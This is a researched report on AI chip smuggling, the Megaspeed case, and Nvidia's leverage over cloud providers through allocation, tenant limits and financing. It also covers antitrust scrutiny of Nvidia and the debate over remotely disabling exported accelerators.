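Owners of smuggled chips can pay someone other than Nvidia to fix them. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in China were repairing restricted Nvidia accelerators. One company in Shenzhen had repaired gaming cards for fifteen years before it took on AI chips in late 2024. It said it was repairing up to 500 a month, at 10,000 to 20,000 yuan each ($1,400 to $2,800), and it had a test room with space for 256 servers. A second Shenzhen company said it could repair up to 200 a month for about a tenth of each chip's original price.

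These are the companies' own figures, and some of the chips may have entered China legally, since Chinese companies could buy A100s without a license until the rules changed in 2022. Those chips are now old enough to fail often. The number of repairs is therefore a poor measure of smuggling, though it is good evidence that owners can get their chips repaired without Nvidia.

Meta has published figures that help to estimate what the missing support costs. In a 54-day training run for its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs and GPU memory caused 220 interruptions, equivalent to about 9 percent of the chips per year. Suppose the chips in a smuggled cluster fail at that rate. A workshop can repair half of the failed chips for a tenth of their purchase price, and the owner has to replace the other half at full price. The yearly cost, as a share of what the owner paid for the chips, is then

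9% × (0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 100%) ≈ 5%.

Over three years that comes to about 15 percent, much less than the 50 percent premium the owner paid for smuggled chips. The estimate leaves out lost computing time and the wages of extra engineers, and the share of chips that workshops can repair is a guess. Even if the true cost were twice as high, a company that badly needed the chips would probably pay it.

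The two Shenzhen companies could together repair 8,400 chips a year. At a failure rate of 9 percent, that would cover the failures in a stock of about 93,000 chips. Around ten other companies also do these repairs.

Nvidia's argument is stronger for its newest systems. A GB300 rack connects 72 GPUs and cools them with liquid, so a leak or a faulty connection can stop many chips at once. Workshops that learned to repair individual H100 boards would have little experience with these racks and few spare parts for them. They would probably improve with practice, as they did with the H100.

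### Training models without Nvidia's engineers

In February 2026 Reuters quoted a senior American official as saying that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably in a data center in Inner Mongolia. Export rules barred the sale of those chips to China. The official was unnamed and did not say how the government knew. When The Information published a similar report two months earlier, Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such smuggling and thought it far-fetched.

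If the official was right, DeepSeek, a leading developer, trained a large model on chips that Nvidia would not service. Meta's experience makes this plausible. Its engineers had to make significant manual interventions in the Llama 3 training run only three times in 54 days, because their own software handled the other interruptions. But Meta could also get new chips from Nvidia, while DeepSeek would have needed its own stock of spares.

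Other reports are weaker evidence. Procurement records show that blacklisted Chinese universities obtained Nvidia chips (Yang, 2026, *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*), but a university can buy a few accelerators for ordinary research. A Chinese model trained on restricted Nvidia chips may not have used smuggled ones, because Chinese companies have also trained models on chips they rented in other countries, which American rules largely allowed until November 2026. The owners of those data centers could buy from Nvidia's partners and get full support.

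### How Megaspeed became an Nvidia cloud partner

The largest unresolved case centers on Megaspeed, a neocloud in Singapore that began in 2023 as an offshoot of the Chinese gaming company 7Road. According to Tom's Hardware, the Chinese government helped finance Megaspeed.

Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider in November 2023. Four days earlier, a holding company owned by Alice Huang, later Megaspeed's chief executive, had transferred Megaspeed to a newly created Singaporean company. About three weeks before the certification, the United States had blocked sales of AI chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) gives these dates, which come from the New York Times. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official interviewed there,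 adds that Megaspeed had no customers and no experience running data centers, and ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash.

Megaspeed then signed up the Chinese technology company Alibaba as its main customer, raised billions of dollars and spent them on chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* puts Megaspeed's purchases since 2023 at more than 136,000 GPUs, for $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion. Sellers did not need a license because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

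Critics allege that Megaspeed was a Chinese company behind a Singaporean front and, separately, that it physically sent chips to China. If the first allegation is true, Megaspeed needed a license for its chips even if they never left Southeast Asia, and anyone who knew this and serviced them would have violated General Prohibition Ten. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no court has ruled on either allegation. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore's police found no offense but warned Alice Huang and barred her from re-entering the country, and that investigations continue.

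American officials also suspect Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. The Justice Department is examining a relationship between her and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not a family member.

### What Nvidia's sales ban did not reach

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, according to the Department of Justice. Nvidia calls this a "voluntary block" because the government had not blacklisted Megaspeed or formally told Nvidia that it needed a license to supply the company (Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*).

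Five months later, in November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips into Malaysia. They were worth about $787 million, or about $45,000 per chip, so they were not discounted leftovers. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found the shipments in Malaysian trade records.

The chips probably came from other Nvidia customers. McGuire suggests they came from Aivres, a Californian company that had been one of Megaspeed's main suppliers. Aivres is an affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the American trade blacklist, but American rules did not stop Nvidia or its partners from selling AI chips to a Chinese-owned company inside the United States. *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* (Haslam, 2026) describes two such customers. One is a "preferred partner" of Nvidia,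 and the other changed its name after the United States blacklisted its parent.

Nvidia had only just begun to ship GB300 systems when it imposed the ban, so most of these chips must have left Nvidia afterward. Nvidia presumably sold them to a server maker or another intermediary, which sold them to Megaspeed. Nvidia sells most of its data-center GPUs through intermediaries, as Tom's Hardware notes, so any sales ban it imposes has this weakness. Nvidia could have told its direct customers not to supply Megaspeed and threatened to sell them fewer chips if they did. It is not publicly known whether it did.

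The ban also did not stop Megaspeed from running the accelerators it already had, and Nvidia helped to maintain them. A company spokesman said that the Commerce Department had allowed Nvidia to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components since the ban. The department may have wanted to avoid punishing a company that it had not yet found guilty of breaking the law. But the permission meant that a suspected smuggler could get official parts while Nvidia was telling the public that smuggled chips were a bad investment because they came without support.

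Nvidia's policy is to refuse service for chips it knows were diverted, so a company suspected of diversion can remain entitled to service until someone proves it. If such a company did send chips to China, it could also send some of its spare parts there.

Nvidia had trouble establishing where Megaspeed's chips were. In November 2025 it told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything in the right place. A month later it said it had checked further warehouses that held the missing hardware, but did not give a number. Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data-center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Bloomberg found that Nvidia's count of the chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners was 50,000 too low. If that count and the total of 136,000 cover the same purchases, Nvidia had missed more than a third of the chips.

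None of this proves that the missing chips went to China, but it shows how hard it would be for Nvidia to decide which chips to stop supporting, even for a large customer it had certified. In November 2026 Megaspeed was still officially an Nvidia Cloud Partner, part of the program through which Nvidia certifies companies that rent out its accelerators.

### From Nvidia's list to the government's

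On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six suspected affiliates in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List. The listing cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). This is a lower standard than finding that they had smuggled chips.

American companies now need a license to sell goods, software or technology to Megaspeed, which the government usually refuses. The rule applies to Nvidia's server makers and distributors as well as Nvidia, so it covers sales through them, which Nvidia's own ban missed. Blacklisted companies also struggle to get spare parts and updates for equipment they already run (Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed*). The listing could therefore end the supply of replacement components that the Commerce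 Department had previously allowed.

McGuire questioned whether the listing would stop any sales of AI chips. Nvidia's chips are mostly made in Asia, and the listing lacked a footnote, often included in earlier listings, that extends the ban to foreign-made products containing American technology. BIS replied that its existing rules on advanced chips already covered sales to Megaspeed wherever the chips were made.

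Even if BIS is right, the listing does not switch off any accelerators. Megaspeed's largest landlord could do more about the accelerators in its buildings, because they need the electricity and cooling it provides. It has dropped Megaspeed as a tenant, but Megaspeed may be able to move the machines elsewhere.

### Jensen Huang's testimony

In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. On December 1, 2026, he spent more than eleven hours in a closed interview with two committees of the House of Representatives. According to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on one of them, Huang admitted under oath that smugglers had diverted some Nvidia chips to China. The Republican majority's summary says he could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how it had vetted the company, or why it had stopped selling to it.

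Two days later Huang testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the committee's chairman (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He said the smuggling happened after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer makers, and that he had "great confidence" that Nvidia's own customers did not send chips to China (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*).

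Huang (2026) went further in the written *Statement of Jensen Huang*, saying he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling" because the problem was too complex, and calling for industry and government to work together. This is hard to reconcile with what Nvidia said in July 2025. If an unsupported chip were really a losing proposition, Nvidia could stop most smuggling by refusing to service smuggled chips, as it already does. The statement cites new compliance staff, a board committee on export controls, and Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's system for checking where chips are, but does not repeat the argument about support.

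Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, including to customers with possible links to China's military. Huang replied that it was hard to identify the end users because "obviously they're not my customers". That fairly describes most tenants, but it is a weaker excuse for not knowing Megaspeed, which Nvidia had certified and whose hardware it had inspected. Huang also said Nvidia was still investigating Megaspeed affiliates it had learned about from recent news reports.

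Huang said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was doing so. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying to the public and to investors (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A Justice Department official said the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. When asked whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about smuggling, Huang said he did not recall.

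The senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and Huang gave no figure. McGuire argues that investigators will have to work out the number from the records of Nvidia and all its customers, data center by data center.

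## Nvidia's hold over cloud providers and compute marketplaces

During 2026, Nvidia began telling cloud companies which tenants they could have if they wanted more chips, although Jensen Huang told the Senate that the people who rent computing power are not his customers. Nvidia has this influence because a neocloud that already owns accelerators usually wants the next generation too, and Nvidia decides which buyers get scarce new chips and how many. A cloud company that displeases Nvidia keeps the chips it has, but it may wait longer for new ones and may lose technical help, referrals or a guarantee on its loans.

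### The Nvidia Cloud Partner program

NVIDIA's *Terms and Definitions* defines an Nvidia Cloud Partner as a partner that buys Nvidia's hardware reference architecture to build a data center for AI work. The reference architecture is a tested design for the whole installation, so a company seems to qualify largely by buying a lot of Nvidia's equipment and arranging it as Nvidia recommends.

In return, Nvidia offers partners training and support. When it introduced the design, it also promised them help from its infrastructure specialists. Nvidia says start-ups in its Inception program can ask partners for free computing credits. Some of those start-ups presumably become paying customers.

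A company can run a GPU cloud without Nvidia partner status. Rafay (2025), which sells software for managing such clouds, offers its own design both to providers that meet Nvidia's partner requirements and to those that do not. A provider outside the partner program still needs Nvidia's permission for commercial hosting, but it can get that separately.

Nvidia's most detailed published requirements are for partners that rent computing capacity to Nvidia, which uses it for DGX Cloud, its own cloud service. Version 2.1 of the requirements lists the service levels that partners must be able to show "to be considered for offtake", meaning for Nvidia to rent some of their machines. Partners must also provide support around the clock, warn Nvidia about maintenance, fix critical security flaws promptly, and deliver the required metrics and logs within 120 seconds.

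Nvidia therefore gets nearly live data about the machines it rents, and it can stop its own work on them without anyone's permission. But version 2.2 describes the requirements as applying to capacity that partners deliver to Nvidia, so they would not obviously entitle it to the same data about a partner's other tenants.

Nvidia does not appear to have published its grounds for removing a partner, or any way to appeal. Partner status is separate from supply. Megaspeed was still a partner in November 2026, about seventeen months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. A cloud that lost its status would lose Nvidia's recommendation and some engineering help, which could worry its lenders, but its accelerators would run as before.

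### DGX Cloud Lepton

Nvidia can also send customers to a cloud. In 2025 it bought Lepton, which resold GPU capacity from other clouds, and added Lepton's marketplace to DGX Cloud (Shih, *NVIDIA adds marketplace capabilities to DGX Cloud through Lepton acquisition*, 2025). It announced the combined service, DGX Cloud Lepton, in May 2025. The first ten participating clouds included CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius and SoftBank, according to insideHPC's *NVIDIA Announces DGX Cloud Lepton for GPU Access across Multi-Cloud Platforms* (2025).

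When a company uses Lepton, an administrator first decides who gets access and how much computing each person may use, and sorts the available GPUs into groups. A developer then packages a program with everything it needs to run, as a container image, and starts it on one of the groups. According to Nvidia, the developer can work on the machine interactively, submit a long job such as a training run, or set up a model to answer requests from users. The cloud provider still owns the machines and keeps them running.

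If Nvidia removed a cloud from Lepton, the cloud would stop getting new customers through the marketplace. Developers who managed their jobs through Lepton might have to move them. The chips would keep working, and the cloud could still rent them out directly. Removal would barely affect CoreWeave, since most of its customers sign multi-year contracts for a fixed capacity. It would do more harm to a small cloud that found most of its customers through Lepton.

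Nvidia could instead close a developer's Lepton account, just as it can suspend users of its other services. This would be much more targeted, because it wouldn't affect the cloud's other tenants. But the developer could then open an account directly with the same cloud and perhaps end up on the same machines. Nvidia is not publicly known to have removed either a cloud or a developer from Lepton.

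It is hard to tell whether Lepton is still open in December 2026, or how many developers use it. On January 8, 2026, Nvidia removed information about early access from its introduction to the service. In late August, it still had a product page offering capacity through partner clouds, and it does not seem to have announced a closure.

Lepton became more important to Nvidia as Nvidia's own cloud business, DGX Cloud, shrank. DGX Cloud had sold computing directly to companies such as Amgen and ServiceNow, using Nvidia chips rented back from Amazon and other large cloud providers. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia rumored to focus DGX Cloud on own research*, insiders said demand stayed low, partly because of high prices, and that Nvidia would use the service mainly for its own research. An Nvidia executive denied any change and said DGX Cloud was fully booked. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia steps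 back from DGX Cloud* describes Lepton as Nvidia's way of directing AI work to its partners instead.

### The July 2026 cut in approved Asian buyers

In July 2026 the Financial Times, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reported that Nvidia had drawn up a white list of approved buyers in Asia that excluded more than half of its previous customers there. *Nvidia builds a white list* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Nvidia had tightened its checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan under pressure from Washington. Nvidia sent out field inspectors and telephoned customers to check that their businesses were genuine, according to *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026).

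Six weeks earlier, on May 31, BIS had confirmed that its license requirement for selling advanced chips to Chinese companies also covers their subsidiaries abroad, so Nvidia had to know who owned its customers.

Excluded companies can reapply if they make changes. Nvidia has not published its criteria, so an honest operator with complicated ownership may not know what to change. Excluded companies keep the chips they have, and nothing in the reports suggests that Nvidia stopped providing them with drivers or repairs.

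### The limits on Chinese tenants

On November 3, 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its data-center partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. Five people familiar with the matter said the rule applied only to new contracts. Nvidia's sales staff passed it on by word of mouth, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* describes the restriction as global. Nvidia would neither confirm nor deny the restriction to the news agency AFP.

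Accounts differ on what the 51% measures. Stan describes it as a share of services, while Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, describes it as a share of revenue and quotes the complaint that the rule "will definitely hurt business". According to a later report, Nvidia refuses to sell to anyone who rents more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies.

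Measuring by GPUs or by revenue can change the result. Suppose a cloud rents 4,500 of its 10,000 GPUs to Chinese companies at $9 an hour each and the rest to others at $7.19. Chinese tenants use 45% of the GPUs but provide 50.6% of the revenue, so the cloud passes a test based on GPUs and fails one based on revenue. With no written rule, the cloud would have to ask its Nvidia sales representative which test applied.

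Two weeks later the American government imposed its own limit. Under a rule that took effect on November 19, a data center outside the United States needs a license to supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance. If the rule counts points the way earlier chip rules do, an H100 has about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Data centers already above the limit have until February 17, 2027 to comply.

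For a large data center, the government's limit is far stricter than Nvidia's. An operator with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 to Chinese companies under Nvidia's 49% cap, more than sixty times what the government allows without a license. Nvidia's cap matters more to small operators. One with 1,000 H100s could rent 700 to Chinese companies without a license, but that would exceed Nvidia's limit of 490.

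Companies that sell Nvidia's chips then went further than either rule. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) describes a November 26 CNBC report that sellers were refusing to supply neoclouds that would rent any of the new capacity to Chinese companies. CNBC's two sources did not say that Nvidia had asked for this. Sellers may have chosen a total ban because it is easier to check than a percentage and safer if a customer's figures are wrong.

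The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had also asked the companies that build its AI servers to halt deliveries to four Southeast Asian countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, until it decided how to comply with the new rule. The halt was quick to apply but too broad, because it also delayed chips for cloud providers there that had no Chinese tenants.

### Customer lists and the return of chips

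In late November 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that Nvidia now requires neoclouds to hand over lists of their customers and the capacity each one needs before it allocates any chips. Nvidia can also reportedly take chips back if a data center falls behind schedule. This account of the report comes from *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). The original is probably The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*, a newsletter about how closely Huang watches the distribution of chips. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the terms.

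Nvidia would learn from the lists who will use its chips, which chip vendors seldom know. But a cloud provider compiles its list before the chips arrive, and it may rent them to someone else a year later. A customer on the list may also be a reseller with customers of its own. Nvidia could ask for a new list at the next allocation and punish a provider that had misled it, but that might be months after the tenant had finished its work.

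There is no public evidence that "taking back" covers chips that a neocloud has already paid for. Faisal writes that Nvidia can reclaim chips if the data center "they were meant for" runs late, which suggests that the chips have not been installed yet. "Taking back" most likely means that Nvidia cancels an allocation and sends the chips to another customer. For example, if a cloud in Malaysia had reserved 5,000 GPUs for a building that would not have power until autumn, Nvidia could send them in spring to a cloud with a finished building.

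Huang described this kind of policy well before 2026. Fortune (2024) reported his assurances that Nvidia allocates its supply fairly, and on the February 2024 earnings call he asked why Nvidia should allocate chips to a data center that was not ready.

Recovering chips after a sale would be much harder. A buyer who has paid for a chip and received it normally owns it, so Nvidia would need a contract that let it buy the chip back. If the cloud had bought its servers from Dell, the buyback right would have to be in its contract with Dell or in a separate one with Nvidia. Neoclouds also often borrow against their GPUs, and a lender would not want Nvidia to take its collateral. The case is less clear if a cloud has paid a deposit on chips still in a warehouse, because the contract would determine whether Nvidia had to refund the deposit.

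Even if Nvidia had such a right over installed chips, someone would have to disconnect the servers and ship them. An operator that refused could keep using them until a court ordered otherwise.

### Guarantees in exchange for a say over tenants

Nvidia came closest to controlling how customers used accelerators already in operation when it helped clouds get financing. In July 2026 it introduced the AI Compute Partnership for smaller clouds that had trouble borrowing. Nvidia reassured lenders by promising to rent any capacity that a cloud could not rent out itself. It also took a share of the revenue from the Nvidia-powered capacity.

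Nvidia told some of these cloud providers that they could rent only to customers it had approved. It also preferred them to spread their capacity among several smaller AI companies rather than rent it all to one large buyer, according to The American Bazaar's *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals amid control, antitrust concerns* (2026), which draws on reports by the Wall Street Journal and Reuters. Some providers resisted, arguing that they should be free to choose their customers. Nvidia employees worried about how much control the company would have and whether it would attract antitrust investigators.

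An approval right of this kind would last as long as the financing contract, so Nvidia could object to a new tenant on chips installed years before. It would still rely on the cloud provider to turn the tenant away. If the provider refused, Nvidia could presumably withdraw its guarantee, which might ruin the provider financially without immediately stopping the tenant's work.

The Wall Street Journal reported in late August that Nvidia had paused some of the deals, less than two months after introducing the program. Nvidia replied on August 28 that its new business model was "still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*. That reply could be true even if Nvidia had paused individual deals, and it doesn't settle whether Nvidia still insists on approving tenants.

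By October, Nvidia had put more than $170 billion at risk to support neoclouds, according to The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*, which compares Nvidia to a central bank. Nvidia has also agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for an Ohio data-center campus that OpenAI will use. In exchange, OpenAI promised that the campus would use only Nvidia equipment, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

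In November Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said the OpenAI guarantee takes effect only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way. Nvidia has also committed to buy up to $32 billion of capacity from neoclouds, but a neocloud must first secure financing, install the equipment and get Nvidia's approval. It therefore has a reason to please Nvidia until it opens.

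### Why scarcity gives the terms force

A cloud provider obeys these terms when losing its place in the queue for new chips would cost it more than losing a tenant. In November 2026, a B300 rented for about $7.19 an hour. At that price, getting 10,000 B300s three months late would cost a provider about $155 million in revenue if it could have rented them all out. A tenant renting 1,000 B300s for a year pays about $63 million, and a provider that drops this tenant can rent the chips to someone else. The provider would therefore probably drop the tenant to avoid the delay.

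Nvidia has usually played down this power. Huang said on a podcast in July 2025 that allocation was simple and that customers could just call him, according to Benzinga's *As Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg And Sam Altman Chase Nvidia AI Chips*. The company has also said that it serves customers in the order they come and does not sell to the highest bidder, as AI-Radar's *Nvidia's AI GPU Allocation Policy* reports. Nvidia could still follow that order among the customers it approves, but if a cloud provider must first submit its customer list, its access to chips no longer depends only on its place in line.

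Nvidia's threat is weaker if a cloud provider can get chips elsewhere. It could buy accelerators from AMD, but it would then need tenants who can do without CUDA. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, which a neocloud cannot afford to do. Even so, they tell Huang before they announce new chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon and Google tip off Jensen Huang before announcing AI chips*. They may do this because they still need a good relationship with Nvidia, whose chips many of their cloud customers want.

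AI developers are also designing chips. Martin Peers of The Information wrote in August 2026 about Jalapeño, the first chip OpenAI designed itself. If such chips work well, developers could ask neoclouds to host them, and the neoclouds would then need less from Nvidia. The exclusivity promise for the Ohio campus presumably keeps Jalapeño out of that site.

In November, after the government announced its rule on Chinese tenants, thousands of B300s went up for resale, many of them meant for data centers that would have served Chinese companies. Rental prices for the B300 fell about 7% in a month. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply". In the example above, a cloud that could buy 10,000 B300s from a reseller would face little or no delay. A reseller with unwanted servers also has less reason than Nvidia to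 ask who will use them.

A glut could reduce Nvidia's power over who gets chips but increase its power over which neoclouds survive. Falling rental prices make neoclouds less profitable and lenders more nervous, so neoclouds may need Nvidia's guarantees more. Investors were already worried by the end of November, when Nebius shares had fallen 26.7% and CoreWeave shares 19.9% since November 13.

### The objection from competition law

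Nvidia's critics object that a company with such a large share of the market should not decide whom its customers may serve. Nvidia could use the same conditions to favor clouds that buy nothing from AMD, or to learn from customer lists which developers it should invest in or sell to directly. It also competes with the clouds whenever it sells computing through its own services.

In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a manufacturer acting alone may generally choose whom it deals with, as long as it is not trying to create or maintain a monopoly. Nvidia could fairly easily defend refusing to supply a cloud provider because its tenant is a suspected smuggler, since no rival chipmaker would lose business. Requiring a provider to use only Nvidia's equipment is legally riskier because it can shut rivals out of the market. Requiring providers to rent only to customers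 Nvidia approves would probably carry the same risk if Nvidia rejected customers who also worked with AMD.

The US Department of Justice has been investigating Nvidia's wider business practices for years, and the investigation was still open in late October 2026, according to Hess (2026), in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*. Press reports in 2024 said that officials were asking whether Nvidia penalized buyers who also used other companies' chips. The department has since added questions about two deals:

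- In September 2026 it was examining whether Nvidia had structured a licensing deal with the chip company Groq, whose founder it also hired, to avoid an antitrust review, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*.
- In October it was asking whether Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, would give it control of a key distribution point for AI, as Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, describes. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia* also mentions concerns about pressure on customers.

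In November, the news site *Semafor* counted three Justice Department proceedings that might concern Nvidia, including an antitrust investigation (Seyfferth, 2026). The department does not appear to have brought an antitrust case against the company.

European authorities have also examined Nvidia, but no charges are publicly known. In September 2023, the French competition authority searched the offices of a graphics-card company that press reports identified as Nvidia. In December 2024, the European Commission unconditionally approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software divides GPUs among users. European law would give officials more room to act than American law does, because it bars a dominant company from treating comparable customers unequally without a good reason. Unpublished criteria and spoken instructions would make such a reason harder to prove, although complying with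 export law would be a strong defense.

Nvidia usually responds to antitrust concerns by saying that it "wins on merit" and that customers can choose whatever product suits them best. It responded to the Financial Times report about Chinese tenants with a political argument instead. It told AFP that America "cannot win the AI race" unless its AI infrastructure succeeds worldwide, and that American policy encourages clouds to build on American technology. This argument explains why Nvidia wants foreign clouds to buy its chips, but not why Nvidia should choose those clouds' tenants.

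China's antitrust case against Nvidia is the most advanced. When China's market regulator approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020, it required Nvidia to keep supplying China on fair and non-discriminatory terms. The regulator opened an investigation in December 2024 and announced a preliminary finding in September 2025 that Nvidia had broken Chinese antitrust law. Nvidia replied that it complies with the law "in all respects". In November 2025, the White House said China would end its investigations of American chip companies, but it is unclear whether the regulator formally closed this one.

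If the case is still open, the limits on Chinese tenants could give the regulator another argument, although the 2020 conditions concern supply to China and the limits apply to clouds elsewhere. China's foreign ministry, asked about the 51% rule, said it was not aware of the report but hoped for a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory business environment". Nvidia would have little room to meet a demand for non-discriminatory treatment, since the American rule now requires licenses for large supplies of computing to Chinese companies.

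## The dispute over remote disabling and a design for licensed chips

Nvidia can decide who gets new chips, but that does not let it stop the chips a customer already runs. In the summer of 2025 the Chinese government suggested that Nvidia could switch off its chips remotely, which Nvidia denied. The dispute grew out of an American bill against smuggling.

### A bill in Washington and a summons in Beijing

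On May 8, 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025). A week later Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, and seven colleagues from both parties introduced a companion bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The bills' main provision would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days.

Another provision gave the Commerce Department a year to study further measures, which in the House bill included "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The department would then have had two years to require whichever measures it judged appropriate. Switching chips off is an obvious way to modify their functionality, though the bill did not mention it. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who had designed chips, cosponsored the bill and was more direct,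 telling Reuters that month that he wanted to prevent chips from starting without a proper export license.

In mid-July the American government said it would again let Nvidia sell China the H20, an accelerator Nvidia had designed to stay within export limits. On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and data security, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of "backdoors" in the H20 and hand over documents. The regulator cited the calls in Congress for tracking features and claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

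The regulator did not name the experts or publish any technical evidence. American researchers had already published several designs for such controls, but these were proposals, not evidence that Nvidia had built one. China also had a commercial reason to raise doubts, because it wanted its companies to buy Chinese accelerators. In August, Chinese officials reportedly urged companies to avoid the H20.

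Nvidia denied the accusation at once and published a longer reply on August 5 that did not mention China or the H20. Apart from the denial, Nvidia used the reply mostly to argue against American proposals to require a kill switch.

### Nvidia's security argument and the answers to it

Nvidia argues that a built-in way to disable chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". If a government can switch off a chip, so can anyone who steals the government's key or finds a flaw in the mechanism. Nvidia says its GPUs are in machines such as CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars.

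Those examples are weaker than they look, because the proposals concern data-center accelerators, and a rule could easily leave out the chip in a CT scanner. Nvidia's chips also already depend on a secret key that Nvidia uses to sign firmware. Someone who stole it could sign firmware that ruined the chips, but would still have to get that firmware onto each machine. Nvidia is right that requiring chips to get regular permission to run would create a new danger, because an attacker could stop thousands of them just by keeping the office that issues the permission offline for long enough.

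The reply's historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt phone calls. The government kept the keys so that it could listen in with legal authorization. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a flaw that let people use the encryption while shutting the government out. This flaw is better evidence that users can escape such controls than that the controls expose them to hackers. The keys held by a regulator that licensed chips would also be less dangerous, since the regulator could use them to stop a chip but not to read its data.

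Supporters of remote disabling sometimes compare it to the feature that locks or wipes a stolen phone. Nvidia answers that the phone's user controls that feature. That difference matters because the owner of a smuggled accelerator is the person the government wants to stop, and a control that the owner could turn off would be useless.

Nvidia compares a chip that can be disabled remotely to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Some American dealers do something similar when they sell cars on credit to risky borrowers. They install a device that keeps the engine from starting if the borrower misses payments. Borrowers agree to this because they might not get a car otherwise. A foreign company might accept a restricted accelerator for the same reason, if it could not otherwise get an export license.

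Much of Nvidia's argument is about secrecy. It writes that there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor, and it objects to controls that work "without user knowledge and consent". Few security experts would disagree. A government could avoid that secrecy by publishing the rules for a licensed chip, letting outsiders test it and telling every buyer about it before the sale. Nvidia's objection to a control "beyond user control" would remain, but Nvidia itself sold chips with such a control when it introduced the mining limiter.

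The argument about trust is harder to answer. Nvidia warns that kill switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology", and the H20 affair suggests it is right. China's regulator summoned Nvidia less than three months after Congress received a bill that called only for a study of ways to modify smuggled chips. Buyers in friendlier countries might also hesitate to build a national data center that officials in Washington could stop. A well-designed license would do little to reassure them, because they fear that the American government would deliberately use it to stop their chips.

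### What outsiders can check

An operator can test part of Nvidia's denial. A command from outside would normally have to reach a GPU through the server's network cards or its management controller, where the operator can record the traffic. If an accelerator kept working for a year on an isolated network, that would show that it does not need a regular signal from Nvidia. Programmers can also read the kernel modules that Nvidia published in 2022.

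These checks cannot rule out a dormant switch that reacts only to one sequence of data, because testers could run the chip for years without sending that sequence. The firmware is also closed. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, so taking one apart layer by layer would be an enormous job for a laboratory, which would learn only about that one chip.

Nvidia could let a trusted laboratory read its source code and chip designs. Britain did this with Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment. From 2010, a center that Huawei paid for, and that British officials later supervised, examined the company's code. The center's engineers struggled for years to confirm that the code they read matched the code running in British phone networks.

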